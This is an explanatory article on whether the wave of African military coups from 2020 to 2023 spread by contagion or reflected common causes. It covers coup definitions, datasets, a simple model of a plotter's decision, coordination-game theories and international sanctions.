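# Coup contagion and the Sahel coups of 2020 to 2023

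## The coups of 2020 to 2023 and what contagion means

Coup contagion is the claim that a coup in one country makes a coup in another more likely. Political scientists have debated it for decades, and the debate revived when soldiers carried out nine successful coups in seven African countries in just over three years, starting in August 2020. They disagree about whether these coups helped cause one another or only happened close together.

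In October 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of an "epidemic" of coups. Researchers are less sure that the coups spread from one country to another. Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023), in *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, examined every coup attempt in Africa from August 2020 to November 2022 and found relatively little evidence that one set off another. Ben Hammou and Powell, in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* (2025), argue that would-be plotters do watch closely when officers elsewhere seize power. If coups spread, a firm response to one also protects governments in other countries. If they merely share causes, punishing the officers in Niger does little to protect Gabon, and outside help would do more good if it addressed those causes.

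### Nine coups in three years

| Date | Country | Leader removed | Leader installed | Months since previous coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2020 | Mali | Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta | Assimi Goïta, as head of the junta | – |
| 20 April 2021 | Chad | None in office (Idriss Déby had died the day before) | Mahamat Déby, his son | 8.0 |
| 24 May 2021 | Mali | Bah Ndaw, interim president | Assimi Goïta | 1.1 |
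| 5 September 2021 | Guinea | Alpha Condé | Mamady Doumbouya | 3.4 |
| 25 October 2021 | Sudan | Abdalla Hamdok, prime minister | Abdel Fattah al-Burhan | 1.6 |
| 24 January 2022 | Burkina Faso | Roch Kaboré | Paul-Henri Damiba | 3.0 |
| 30 September 2022 | Burkina Faso | Paul-Henri Damiba | Ibrahim Traoré | 8.2 |
| 26 July 2023 | Niger | Mohamed Bazoum | Abdourahamane Tchiani | 9.8 |
| 30 August 2023 | Gabon | Ali Bongo | Brice Oligui Nguema | 1.1 |

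The dates up to 2022 come from Chin and Kirkpatrick, and those for Niger and Gabon come from AFP's *Africa coups* (2025). Powell, Reynolds and Chacha, writing for ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, date Mali's second coup to 21 May, three days before Chin and Kirkpatrick's date.

The first coup began as a mutiny at the Kati army camp outside Mali's capital, and around midnight Keïta resigned on state television. The officers later gave the interim presidency to Ndaw, a retired soldier, and made Goïta his vice president. When Ndaw dropped two former junta members from the cabinet the following May, soldiers arrested him within hours and Goïta took the presidency. In Chad, after Idriss Déby died fighting rebels, the army suspended the constitution and installed his son, passing over Haroun Kabadi, the president of the National Assembly, who was next in line. Guinea's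 special forces broke off a training course with American Green Berets, drove to the capital and detained Condé. In Sudan the army shared power with civilians until Burhan, the head of state, dissolved the joint council and arrested the prime minister.

In Burkina Faso, a lieutenant colonel led a coup in January 2022, and a captain overthrew him that September. Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president. In Gabon, officers seized power less than an hour after the authorities declared Bongo the winner of an election.

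The gaps between coups averaged four and a half months but varied widely. Five coups fell in the nine months between April 2021 and January 2022. The next two gaps were eight and ten months, and then Gabon's coup followed Niger's by 35 days. Mali's coup of 2021 and Burkina Faso's of September 2022 were each a "coup within a coup", in which officers removed the head of a transition that their own group had set up. Those two probably deserve less weight as evidence of foreign influence, because they arose from domestic disputes between allies.

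By August 2023, six of the seven countries formed an unbroken chain from the Atlantic to the Red Sea. Guinea borders Mali, which borders Burkina Faso and Niger. Those two also border each other. Niger borders Chad, and Chad borders Sudan. The common name "Sahel coups", after the dry belt along the southern edge of the Sahara, fits only some of the seven. Guinea, a wetter country on the Atlantic coast, is Sahelian only in a loose sense. Gabon, the seventh country, is on the equator and borders Cameroon, Equatorial Guinea and the Republic of the Congo, none of which had a successful coup in these years.

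Only two of the eight steps from one coup to the next crossed a shared border, from Mali to Guinea in 2021 and from Burkina Faso to Niger in 2023. The geographic pattern is stronger if any earlier successful coup in a neighbouring country since August 2020 counts, not just the most recent one. Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso and Niger each had at least one such neighbour, while Chad and Gabon had none.

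### What counts as a coup

The figure of nine depends on the definition of a coup. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the usual one. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. The attempt counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

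This definition excludes lawful pressure, so Powell and Thyne leave out the Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. It also excludes plots and rumours, which governments have reason to invent when they want an excuse for repression. The perpetrators must come from inside the state, so a rebel offensive is not a coup, and neither was the Tanzanian invasion that drove out Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979. Mutinies over food rations and self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes unconstitutional powers, do not count because nobody is trying to remove the head of government. The definition does not require a minimum number of deaths.

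Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Still, it classifies cases like the Soviet Union in 1991, where the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, as failures. Their current dataset page also counts a coup as successful when the perpetrators' "agents" hold power, which helps cover cases like Mali in 2020, where the officers made someone else president. Contributors to the *ISR Conceptualizing Coups Forum* grant that narrow definitions have helped scholars study causes, but object that other important events, many of them once called coups, now get less attention.

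Some such rule was necessary because the older lists were unreliable. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets and found 1,259 separate alleged coups, of which they could confirm 450. The rest included 171 that they found no trace of, 167 that involved no overt attempt to take power, and 153 that were rebel fighting. After they added seven more, the final list had 457 attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

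Sources disagree about whether the army's takeover in Chad in 2021 was a coup. The army blocked the lawful successor after rebels killed the president, so it did not remove a sitting leader. Powell, Reynolds and Chacha treat this as a coup and compare it with Togo in 2005, where the army also passed over the head of the National Assembly in favour of a dead president's son. The African Union suspended Togo and endorsed sanctions, but it avoided the word "coup" for Chad. Colpus, a dataset of coup types and characteristics on which Chin and Kirkpatrick rely, includes Chad. AFP leaves it out, and so lists ten successful African coups from 2020 to the end of 2025, while Ben Hammou and Powell list eleven.

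Without Chad, the wave has eight coups. Sudan is also cut off from the chain of neighboring countries that had coups, because it does not border Niger. A researcher who measures contagion by counting coups in neighboring countries will get a somewhat different answer depending on whether they classify that one day's events in N'Djamena as a coup.

Failed attempts are even harder to count. Powell's list for 2021 to 2023, as reported by Index on Censorship, has five: Niger and Sudan in 2021, Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe in 2022, and Sudan again in 2023. A list on allAfrica, a news site, adds The Gambia in 2022. Chin and Kirkpatrick include Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé but note that critics in both countries suspected the events were staged. They add that the Guinea-Bissau episode was not a coup attempt if the country's soldiers took no part. Ben Hammou and Powell call the December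 2025 attempt in Benin the fifth failure since 2020, but it would be the sixth by Powell's earlier list.

Over longer periods, the differences between the datasets add up. Colpus lists 21 coup attempts in Africa in the 2010s, while The Hindu, using Powell and Thyne's data, gives an average of 1.7 a year, or about 17 for the decade. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a third dataset, which also includes conspiracies and coups by rebels. One update added 94 events, 66 of which Powell and Thyne had discarded. A later version added 67 more, 47 of which came from a comparison with Colpus. Successful coups are easy to identify because the country has a new ruler, so a finding about contagion based on successful coups is less affected by these disagreements than one based on all attempts.

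### The wave against the long record

Nine coups in three years is a lot by recent standards, but not by older ones. The figures below are from Colpus up to 2022 and from Powell and Thyne's data for 2023.

| Period | Coup attempts in Africa | Successful | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s | 37 to 44 | 16 to 26 | about 4 |
| 2000s | 23 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 2010s | 21 | 10 | 2.1 |
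| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Africa averaged 3.5 coup attempts a year from 2020 to 2023. *Revisiting Coup Contagion*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, counts at least 214 attempts in Africa since 1960, or about 3.3 a year, of which 106 succeeded. So the wave brought the continent back to roughly its long-run average. After Sudan's coup in October 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that Africa had not had so many military coups since colonial rule ended, which Powell, Reynolds and Chacha call hyperbolic.

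The wave was striking because it followed a quiet period. Between 2015 and 2018, the Foreign Policy Research Institute counts only failed attempts in Burundi and Burkina Faso and one successful coup in Africa, which removed Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe in November 2017. Before Mugabe's fall, the continent had gone more than two years without an attempt, its longest such stretch since decolonisation. (Colpus differs here as well. Its only years without an attempt are 2007 and 2018, so it must include at least one in 2016.) Then 2021 had as many attempts as the previous six years combined, with the most attempts in a year since 1991 and the most successes since 1999.

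The trend is similar when measured as the share of countries affected, which allows for the growing number of independent states. Chin and Kirkpatrick calculate that at the peak in the 1960s, nearly 30 percent of African states had suffered a coup attempt in the previous two years. The figure was under 2 percent by 2018 and 13 percent at the end of 2022. The rise was almost entirely in Africa. Of the 12 coup attempts that Colpus records worldwide from 2020 to 2022, 11 took place there and the other in Myanmar. Any explanation based on a worldwide change, such as the pandemic, has to account for why other regions had so few coup attempts.

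### After Gabon

No coup succeeded in Africa for 25 months after Gabon's. Then, on 14 October 2025, an elite army unit took power in Madagascar after weeks of youth protests, and its colonel, Michael Randrianirina, replaced President Andry Rajoelina, according to UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026). On 26 November officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed Umaro Sissoco Embaló a day before the election results were due. They installed General Horta N'Tam, who promised a one-year transition, according to allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026). His government has since postponed elections until November 2028, ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports. Soldiers in Benin attempted a coup on 7 December 2025 but failed.

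Kikiowo, a doctoral researcher writing on a university blog, mentions another attempt in Burkina Faso on 3 January 2026, but this is weak evidence for adding it to the list. Niger's junta survived an attack by its own soldiers on 29 August 2026. The Associated Press calls this a mutiny in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (ABC News, 2026). Ben Hammou describes it as an apparent attempt to take power in *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses* (allAfrica, 2026). Powell and Thyne have tentatively coded it as a coup attempt, but warn that substantial revisions to their data are coming. As of early December 2026, Guinea-Bissau's appears to be Africa's latest successful coup.

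### Clustering, common shocks and contagion

Clustering means that coups occur close together in place or time, whatever the reason. For example, DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) counts two coups and one foiled coup within eight weeks in late 2025. The dates alone don't show what caused them, because even unconnected events sometimes occur close together.

A common shock is an outside event or trend, such as the end of the Cold War, that raises the risk of a coup in several countries at once. African governments lost their foreign patrons while facing painful economic reforms and new demands for democracy, and Powell, Reynolds and Chacha note that coup attempts spiked. Officers could feel these pressures without hearing about a coup in another country. The Foreign Policy Research Institute compares this to cancer, which can become more common among people who share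 an environment even though few cancers pass from person to person.

Contagion means that the first coup itself changes the odds of the second, or, in the standard wording quoted by the institute, that an event in one place "alters the probability of its occurrence in another". The South African writer Ruth First saw a case of it in Ghana in 1966, when the army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah a month after a coup in Nigeria. She thought that if anything had made the Ghanaian coup inevitable, it was the Nigerian one.

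Contagion means that a coup in one country makes a coup next door more likely than it would have been, in the same month, without the first coup. If the yearly risk of a coup in Niger is 3 percent while Mali is calm and 6 percent after a coup in Mali, with everything else equal, that is contagion. Suppose instead that an insurgency raises the risk in both countries from 3 to 6 percent, and that neither army responds to the other. Coups in Niger will still be more frequent in the years when Mali has one, because the insurgency raises the risk in both countries at the same time. Someone who simply tallied coup dates would infer contagion in both cases, although there is none in the second.

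Both processes can also operate at once, so the useful question is how much each contributes. Poverty and a history of coups explain much of why some countries are vulnerable, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that conditions that change so slowly are unlikely to explain why coups come in waves. Mali and Niger had no coups in 2017, though they were as poor then as they were a few years later. The timing must therefore be due to chance, to something that changed in several countries around 2020, or to the coups themselves.

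## How a coup abroad could change a plotter's decision

If Mali's coups made Niger's more likely, they did so by changing someone's decision in Niger. The most obvious candidate is an officer considering a coup, but it could also be the soldiers he needed to follow him. Much of the disagreement about contagion is about what these people pay attention to and how much weight they give a foreign coup compared with what they have seen at home.

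### The plotter's choice

A short formula helps to keep the possible influences apart:

expected gain = p(B − S) − (1 − p)C

The chance of success is p, and the value of holding power is B. S is the penalties that follow success, such as sanctions, lost aid or other governments' refusal to recognise the new one. C is the loss from failure, which for a ringleader may mean prison, exile or death. The plotter attempts a coup if the expected gain is greater than zero, the value of doing nothing. This happens when p exceeds C/(B − S + C).

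The economists Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) use nearly the same expression in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*. They give each participant a payoff of Pb − (1 − P)k, where b is the benefit of success and k the loss from failure. Their b corresponds to B − S here. Separating B from S is useful for studying contagion because an officer can learn a lot from a foreign coup about how other states treat a new junta, but rather less about what power would be worth to him at home.

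The formula simplifies by treating a conspiracy as one man's decision and assuming that waiting carries no risk. An officer who expects to be arrested next week might reasonably attempt a coup with poor odds. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models a similar pressure. In the model, the winners of a coup purge the losers, so officers who would prefer to stay neutral have a reason to move first.

### What a foreign coup could change

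The simplest possibility is that officers who see a coup succeed abroad raise their estimate of p, in which case a failure should lower it. Ben Hammou told ADF Magazine, which covers African security, that potential coup leaders watch what difficulties arise during a coup, and that others are less likely to follow when plotters fail and suffer for it. Harsh treatment of the losers would also raise officers' estimate of C. So the effect of a coup abroad should depend on how it turned out, and a run of failures could make a coup at home less likely.

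Officers might also learn tactics from a coup abroad, such as which barracks to take first or when to go on television. Few people on either side of the debate think this matters much, since seizing a building and blocking a road are ordinary military skills. Powell and Ben Hammou think plotters follow events abroad, but they wrote in Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021) that the plotters of that year were probably not learning tactics from one another. They thought the useful lesson was that foreign governments would do little to punish the next coup, as recent ones had suggested.

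Plotters can misjudge how others will respond to a coup. The Foreign Policy Research Institute repeats a suggestion that the men who tried to seize power in Gabon in 1964 expected their coup to be accepted, as an earlier one in the Republic of the Congo had been. Instead, France intervened and restored President Léon M'ba to office. If that suggestion is right, the failed attempt still counts as contagion, because the coup in Congo made it more likely.

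B can change too. If junta leaders become heroes, joining them looks more attractive, and a new military ruler can expect less trouble from the public. On allAfrica, Ben Hammou and Powell note that Goïta and Traoré are popular outside their own countries, and attribute this to their anti-colonial language about France and their defiance of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. They also cite surveys by Afrobarometer, a polling network, in which support for army rule in Benin rose from under 11 percent in the round that ended in 2013 to 19 percent by 2021, and has since reached about a third. This evidence is suggestive at best. Traoré took power only in 2022, so he can't have caused the first part of the rise, and disappointment with Benin's own government could explain some of the rest.

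The most direct channel is sponsorship. A friendly government can give plotters money and weapons, promise to recognise them if they win and offer them refuge if they lose, which would raise p and lower S and C. According to Good Authority, Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was rumoured to have promoted dozens of plots, and critics accuse the United Arab Emirates and Egypt of similar behaviour. Gaddafi's plots would be a kind of contagion, because the 1969 coup that brought him to power gave him a state with which to sponsor them. If an outside power that never had a coup backs plots in several countries, that is a common shock.

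### A worked example

Suppose that B = 100, S = 30 and C = 80, and that the plotter thinks he has an even chance of success. All the numbers in this example are invented. His expected gain is 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 80 = −5, so he does not attempt a coup.

Suppose the plotter bases his even chance on the 20 past coup attempts he knows of, 10 of which succeeded. If a coup abroad then succeeds, his p rises to 11/21, or about 52 percent, and the gain rises to about −1.4, so he still waits. If instead he sees a foreign junta escape with light penalties and lowers his estimate of S to 5, the gain is +7.5 even with p still at one half, and he acts.

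| What the plotter has seen | p | S | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign coup | 10/20 | 30 | −5.0 |
| One foreign coup fails | 10/21 | 30 | −8.6 |
| One foreign coup succeeds | 11/21 | 30 | −1.4 |
| Two foreign coups succeed | 12/22 | 30 | +1.8 |
| Penalties abroad turn out light | 10/20 | 5 | +7.5 |
| One foreign coup succeeds and penalties are light | 11/21 | 5 | +11.7 |

While S stays at 30, he needs p to be above 53 percent. If he had known of only four earlier attempts, two of them successful, one foreign success would have been enough, because it would have raised his p from 50 to 60 percent. The more coups an officer already knows about, the less one more changes his p. He would probably also give a foreign case less weight because it involves a different army. In the example, a single foreign success would have to count for nearly one and a half of the cases he already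 knew to raise his p above 53 percent.

In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Naunihal Singh of the US Naval War College makes much the same point. He notes that the eight countries with coup attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 are among those with the most attempts since 1950. Sudan had had sixteen since independence, Burkina Faso and Guinea-Bissau nine each, and Mali eight, so officers there didn't need foreign examples to show them that a coup could work.

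The result also depends on how close the plotter already is to acting. If failure meant a loss of 200 instead of 80, he would start at −65, and a foreign success combined with light penalties would raise that only to about −45. Contagion of this kind would appear in countries that were already near a coup and in few others.

An even chance is at least realistic, since about half of African coup attempts have succeeded, by the Foreign Policy Research Institute's count. But Capozza argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate reflects the odds they are willing to accept and reveals little about the governments they attack. If that is right, an officer would be mistaken to read the record as his own odds, because it includes only people who had already decided that an attempt was worth making. A success abroad shows him mainly that somebody else's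 prospects were good.

A single event should sometimes change minds a great deal. Chen and Suen (2014), in *Falling Dominoes*, model people who are unsure whether governments in general are hard or easy to overthrow. They had revolutions and currency attacks in mind, not coups. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that attempts succeed 2 percent of the time, and sees a 5 percent chance that they succeed 40 percent of the time. (These figures are invented too.) After one success elsewhere, he should raise the chance of the higher success rate from 5 percent to 51 percent. He also knows that others have seen the same event and can draw the same conclusion, which makes him bolder still. But if the two possible success rates were 45 and 55 percent, the same event would raise the chance of the higher one only from 5 percent to 6.

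Coup attempts succeed about half the time, so they look more like the second case. Perhaps the quiet years before 2020 had persuaded some officers that nobody could get away with a coup any longer. The coup in Mali would have surprised them, and probably changed their estimate of S more than their estimate of p.

### Coups as coordination games

So far, p has been a number that the plotter estimates. Once a coup begins, p depends on what other soldiers do, and each of them is trying to guess what the rest will do. Suppose a coup needs six of the ten battalion commanders around a capital. A commander who expects the other nine to join can join safely, but if he expects them to stay loyal, joining could ruin him. Either expectation comes true if all ten share it. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

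Singh developed this account in *Seizing Power* (2014) from 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He rejects the idea that a coup is a kind of battle, which the more capable side wins, or a kind of election, in which soldiers back the side they agree with. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their politics had little to do with the side they took. They backed the side they expected to win, out of self-interest and for the sake of their men. Fear of civil war also leads officers to join the likely winner. In a 2022 interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh described officers who preferred one side but joined the other because it was starting to win and they wanted to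 avoid bloodshed.

Plotters head for the broadcasting station because their announcement works best if it persuades soldiers that the coup has already succeeded, whether or not that is true. In Moscow in 1991 the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that troops were deserting the plotters, and the plotters called off their attack on the parliament. Orbach, a historian, accepts the general account but thinks Singh takes it too far. Seven of the eight case studies in Singh's book are Ghanaian. In Japan in 1936 some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win, until the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. In Turkey in 2016 the rebels captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan still reached the public through an aide's phone.

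*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) gives one formal version of this idea, in which officers want to join a coup only if others join. When a government survives an attempt, every officer learns that it is fairly strong and knows that the others have learned it too. They may then all stay loyal, however unhappy they become, because none expects the others to join a coup. This helps to explain why new governments, which have not yet survived an attempt, are so vulnerable. The paper also covers outcomes in which officers try again later.

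Coordination also makes p depend on the other terms of the formula. Baker and colleagues measure a government's strength on a scale where a government at 0 falls even if nobody joins the coup and a government above 1 survives even if everybody does. If soldiers can judge that strength very precisely, the government falls when its strength is no greater than b/(b + k). With the invented figures from the example, this threshold is 0.47 when S is 30 and 0.54 when S is 5. If followers expect the lighter penalties to apply to them too, they are more willing to join, and some governments fall that would otherwise have survived. In that case the plotter's gain of +7.5 is an underestimate. However, Baker and colleagues treat each country and year as a separate game, so their model contains no foreign coups. They also note that laboratory experiments have given this family of models only limited support.

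Events at home can change what soldiers expect of each other. Singh told Democracy Paradox that in a country where the last coup succeeded, soldiers reason that this one may succeed too, and that their comrades will probably think so. In the model in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, mass protests signal to elites how citizens feel, and elites overreact to the signal because it is public.

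A coup in a neighbouring country is as public as a protest at home. Any officer in Niger's capital, Niamey, will have heard about the coups in Mali and Burkina Faso, and will know that his colleagues have too. But unlike a protest in Niamey, which shows that people in Niger are angry, a coup in Burkina Faso mostly provides information about Burkina Faso's army. It could help soldiers in Niger coordinate only if they thought their comrades took the neighbouring army as a guide to their own. That is conceivable for armies that share a language, similar training and the same jihadist enemies, but hard to believe for most pairs of countries.

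### The case for transmission

Earlier writers on African armies thought that soldiers took their neighbours as a guide. Ruth First (1970), in *The Barrel of a Gun*, wrote that whatever the soldiers of one state did today, "their confreres next door may do tomorrow". She had in mind an old-boy network, since many officers of the newly independent states had served in the same colonial armies and followed the careers of men they knew. The political scientist Onyeonoro Kamanu, writing about the 1960s coups in Britain's former colonies, made a similar argument about military academies such as Sandhurst. He thought that contacts and shared experiences there had created a degree of *esprit de corps* across borders, which made it easier for officers to influence one another.

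A foreign coup would influence a plotter more if he had trained with the men who carried it out. He would have a better idea of how they compare with him and his colleagues, and he might be able to ask them how they managed it. If he knows nothing about them, he can learn little from the news that a president has fallen.

The best-known sequence ran along the West African coast. Some observers thought that General Christophe Soglo's coup in Benin had probably strengthened the resolve of officers in neighbouring Nigeria, who struck in January 1966. The Ghanaian coup followed a month later, and First linked it to Nigeria's. Kwame Nkrumah also attributed his overthrow in Ghana to foreign influence, but he blamed the American, British and West German embassies rather than an earlier coup. He repeated an allegation that the US ambassador had offered the plotters thirteen million dollars, though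 First notes that he does not say who made it.

Some experts believe Jerry Rawlings's 1981 coup in Ghana inspired a series of "coups from below", in which junior ranks overthrew their superiors as well as the government. The most famous of these brought Thomas Sankara to power in Burkina Faso in 1983. Shared military academies don't explain this link very well, because Ghana had been a British colony and Burkina Faso a French one. If Rawlings did influence Sankara's coup, it was more likely by showing what a junior officer could do.

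All of this evidence comes from observers who noticed that one coup followed another and that the officers had something in common. It includes no testimony from a plotter that a foreign coup led him to act.

### The case against

Michael Miller, Michael Joseph and Dorothy Ohl make the fullest theoretical objection to coup contagion. According to allAfrica's summary of their view, would-be plotters pay closer attention to events at home than to coups abroad. The three researchers accept that protests and democratic transitions spread between countries, and ask whether the usual explanations for this would apply to coups.

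One explanation is emulation, in which people copy an action because it has gained prestige. Miller and his co-authors doubt that officers look up to neighbouring armies, which are often rivals, and argue that nobody has ever regarded a coup as honourable in itself. Traoré's popularity counts against this argument, at least if officers, and not only crowds, admire him.

The argument that plotters learn little from coups abroad is stronger. Officers already know how to use force, whereas protesters are often amateurs who need ideas about how to organise and what to expect from the police. Whether a coup succeeds also depends on personal loyalties and institutions that differ from one country to the next.

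The remaining explanation involves focal points, events that let people who cannot talk to each other act at the same time. A dozen conspirators can meet in a room, so they don't need one the way a crowd of thousands does. Miller and his co-authors agree with Singh that a coup becomes a coordination game once it is under way and many more soldiers have to choose sides, but they think a foreign coup is unlikely to affect what those soldiers believe about each other's loyalties. That is plausible, but it is a judgement, and they concede that they cannot rule out contagion on theoretical grounds.

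Their arguments mostly concern p and the prestige of coups. They say less about S because they regard the international response to coups as part of an environment that all countries share, not as contagion. This is partly a question of definition. If the African Union announced that it would no longer suspend juntas, officers everywhere would face a lower S at once, which would be a common shock. But if officers learned of the Union's new leniency only by watching what happened to one junta, that junta's coup would itself have changed the odds of coups elsewhere.

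### What plotters say

Singh's interviews come closest to direct evidence. Officers who had plotted and attempted coups in West Africa told Singh that they knew about coups in other countries but did not consider them relevant to their own decisions. They had concentrated on conditions at home, especially the army's concerns.

He talked to participants for around six hours each and interviewed other people who knew them, but he told Democracy Paradox that this did not help him establish their motives. Some explained very convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he then found out that they had started plotting a coup, or at least considering one, years earlier. If interviews like these cannot show whether a plotter acted to defend democracy, they probably cannot show whether a foreign coup influenced him either. Coup-makers also have a motive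 to deny foreign influence, since responding to a national emergency sounds better than imitation. The Ghanaian officers' accounts of choosing sides deserve more trust, because few soldiers would invent a story in which they waited to see who was winning.

The denials are still some evidence against a large influence. If foreign coups had weighed heavily on these plotters, some of them should have said so, and Singh does not mention any who did. A smaller influence would be easier to miss. In the invented example, one foreign success raised the expected gain by less than four points, and a plotter might well not remember that decades later. He could also truthfully say that he never thought about a coup in a neighboring country, even if that coup had led him to assume sanctions would be mild.

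The interviews for *Seizing Power* also predate the recent wave, so they are not evidence of what officers in Niamey were thinking in July 2023. Singh says he could ask his questions partly because people believed at the time that the era of coups was over. He writes that there is little evidence of emulation or learning in the coups of 2021 and early 2022, but adds that it is difficult to tell from the outside.

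## What plotters learn from the punishment or acceptance of a coup

Officers in other countries learn right away that a coup has succeeded, but they learn how its leaders are punished only over the following months and years, as other governments decide whether to impose sanctions and how long to keep them. Ben Hammou and Powell argue on allAfrica that the spread of coups depends partly on this response. Ben Hammou told ADF Magazine that weak, late or inconsistent penalties can persuade officers that an illegal seizure of power has few consequences. Guterres has likewise said that some military leaders feel they have "total impunity". Lenient treatment of one junta lowers the penalties that the next plotters expect, and a junta's long stay in office makes power look more valuable to them.

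There is good evidence that African juntas are punished less than they were twenty years ago, but it is much harder to show that this has led anyone to attempt a coup.

### Rules and penalties

For most of the Cold War, officers who seized power could expect little trouble from abroad. According to research cited by Singh, Western governments and the international bodies close to them condemned fewer than 30 percent of coups between 1975 and 1989. By 1990 most coups drew condemnation from at least one of them, and between 2005 and 2009 every coup did. This reflects what political scientists call the anti-coup norm, the shared rule that governments installed by coup should face condemnation and penalties. Coup-makers adjusted what they told the public. After the Cold War, successful ones were three times as likely as before to deny that they had carried out a coup, and 45 percent more likely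 to describe their rule as temporary.

African states wrote the norm against coups into their own rules. The Organisation of African Unity had long put non-interference first, but its Lomé Declaration of 2000 set out a common response to unconstitutional changes of government. ECOWAS adopted a protocol on democracy and good governance in 2001. The African Union, which replaced the older organisation, followed with a binding charter that took effect in 2012. According to *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a Council on Foreign Relations guide for American officials, these texts require that a country be suspended after a coup. The coup leaders then have six months to restore constitutional order, including through elections in which they may not stand. If they don't, they face travel bans, asset freezes and prosecution.

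A full response escalates from condemnation to suspension, then to sanctions and finally to a threat of force. The early steps do the junta little harm. Membership of the African Union brings mainly diplomatic benefits, so Singh doubts that suspension deters anybody. Freezing foreign assets works only against coup leaders who have them, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that those in the countries most at risk rarely do. Trade bans and closed borders hurt the junta far more, but they also hurt ordinary people and the neighbours who impose them. The Council finds that threats of force have succeeded only when governments backed them with action, often by sending ground troops.

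The main American penalty is Section 7008, a clause in the annual law that funds foreign aid. It began in 1985 as a condition on aid to El Salvador, and Congress widened it to all countries a year later. It stops most direct aid to a government if the army overthrows a "duly elected" leader or plays a decisive part in the overthrow. The restrictions end when the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. A more recent amendment also lets the secretary waive them for individual programmes on national security grounds.

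The clause does not oblige the State Department to decide whether a coup has happened, so officials can avoid cutting aid by never making a decision, as they did over Egypt in 2013.

### Six coups and what followed

| Coup | Response abroad | What the coup-makers kept or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 2017 | No African Union suspension | The army's ally Emmerson Mnangagwa became president and won the 2018 election |
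| Chad, 2021 | No African Union suspension and no US coup restrictions | Déby stayed in office and won the 2024 election |
| Mali, 2020 and 2021 | African Union suspension, ECOWAS trade and financial sanctions, US restrictions | Goïta has stayed in power without an election, but lost US aid and French military support |
| Niger, 2023 | ECOWAS sanctions and a threat of invasion, US restrictions | Tchiani has stayed in power without an election, but lost US aid |
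| Gabon, 2023 | US restrictions, with an exception for maritime security | Oligui Nguema won the 2025 election, and the US lifted its restrictions |

Singh found in 2022 that the African Union had suspended every member that had a successful coup since 2010, except Zimbabwe and Chad. The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds Sudan, which the union did not suspend immediately after its 2019 coup. In Zimbabwe, many people welcomed Mugabe's fall, and foreign governments barely objected. Some observers warned at the time that this would encourage plotters elsewhere. They deserve some credit for saying so well before the wave began, although it is fairly safe to predict more coups in Africa.

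The African Union did not suspend Chad, on the grounds that it was fighting an insurgency. Singh calls this reasoning specious, since Mali and Burkina Faso were fighting insurgencies too and the Union suspended both. Chad's transition, planned for 18 months, took three years. The Union was also lenient towards civilian presidents who seized extra powers. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, points out that Tunisia joined the Union's Peace and Security Council in February 2022, seven months after its president suspended the constitution.

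Mali faced the harshest economic sanctions. In January 2022, after Goïta proposed delaying the return to democracy for five years, ECOWAS froze the government's assets at the regional central bank, stopped travel between Mali and other member states, and banned much of their trade with it. Similar measures after the 2020 coup had reportedly cut imports by as much as 30 percent. But Guinea, which was also ruled by a junta, and Mauritania, which was not in ECOWAS, assured Goïta that they would not enforce the embargo. Meat prices rose in Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal. The junta blamed ECOWAS and France for Malians' hardship, and according to International IDEA's *The new model of coups d'état in Africa*, some analysts think the sanctions increased support for the junta.

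In July 2022 ECOWAS gave way, without getting the concessions it wanted, according to Singh. The junta did pass a new electoral law and propose a two-year transition, with a presidential election in 2024, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported. But the election did not take place, and by July 2025 the junta had postponed it indefinitely and suspended political parties, according to Index on Censorship's *Africa’s appetite for coups grows as military leaders strengthen their grip* (2025).

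After Niger's coup a year later, ECOWAS went further and threatened to invade to restore Bazoum, but never did. Nigeria closed its border, which angered people in Niger, and the junta turned to Russia. The United States waited 76 days before applying Section 7008 while it tried to negotiate a transition and keep its military access. It failed at both. The junta has repeatedly delayed elections, and it forced American troops to leave. French troops left too. The junta partly chose to lose these partners, so the loss was not entirely a penalty.

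The regional response to Gabon's coup was weaker from the start. Gabon's Central African bloc has no serious ambition to enforce standards of government, according to the BBC's *Gabon coup*. The United States restricted aid, but in 2024 it used the new waiver for the first time to keep supporting Gabon's maritime security.

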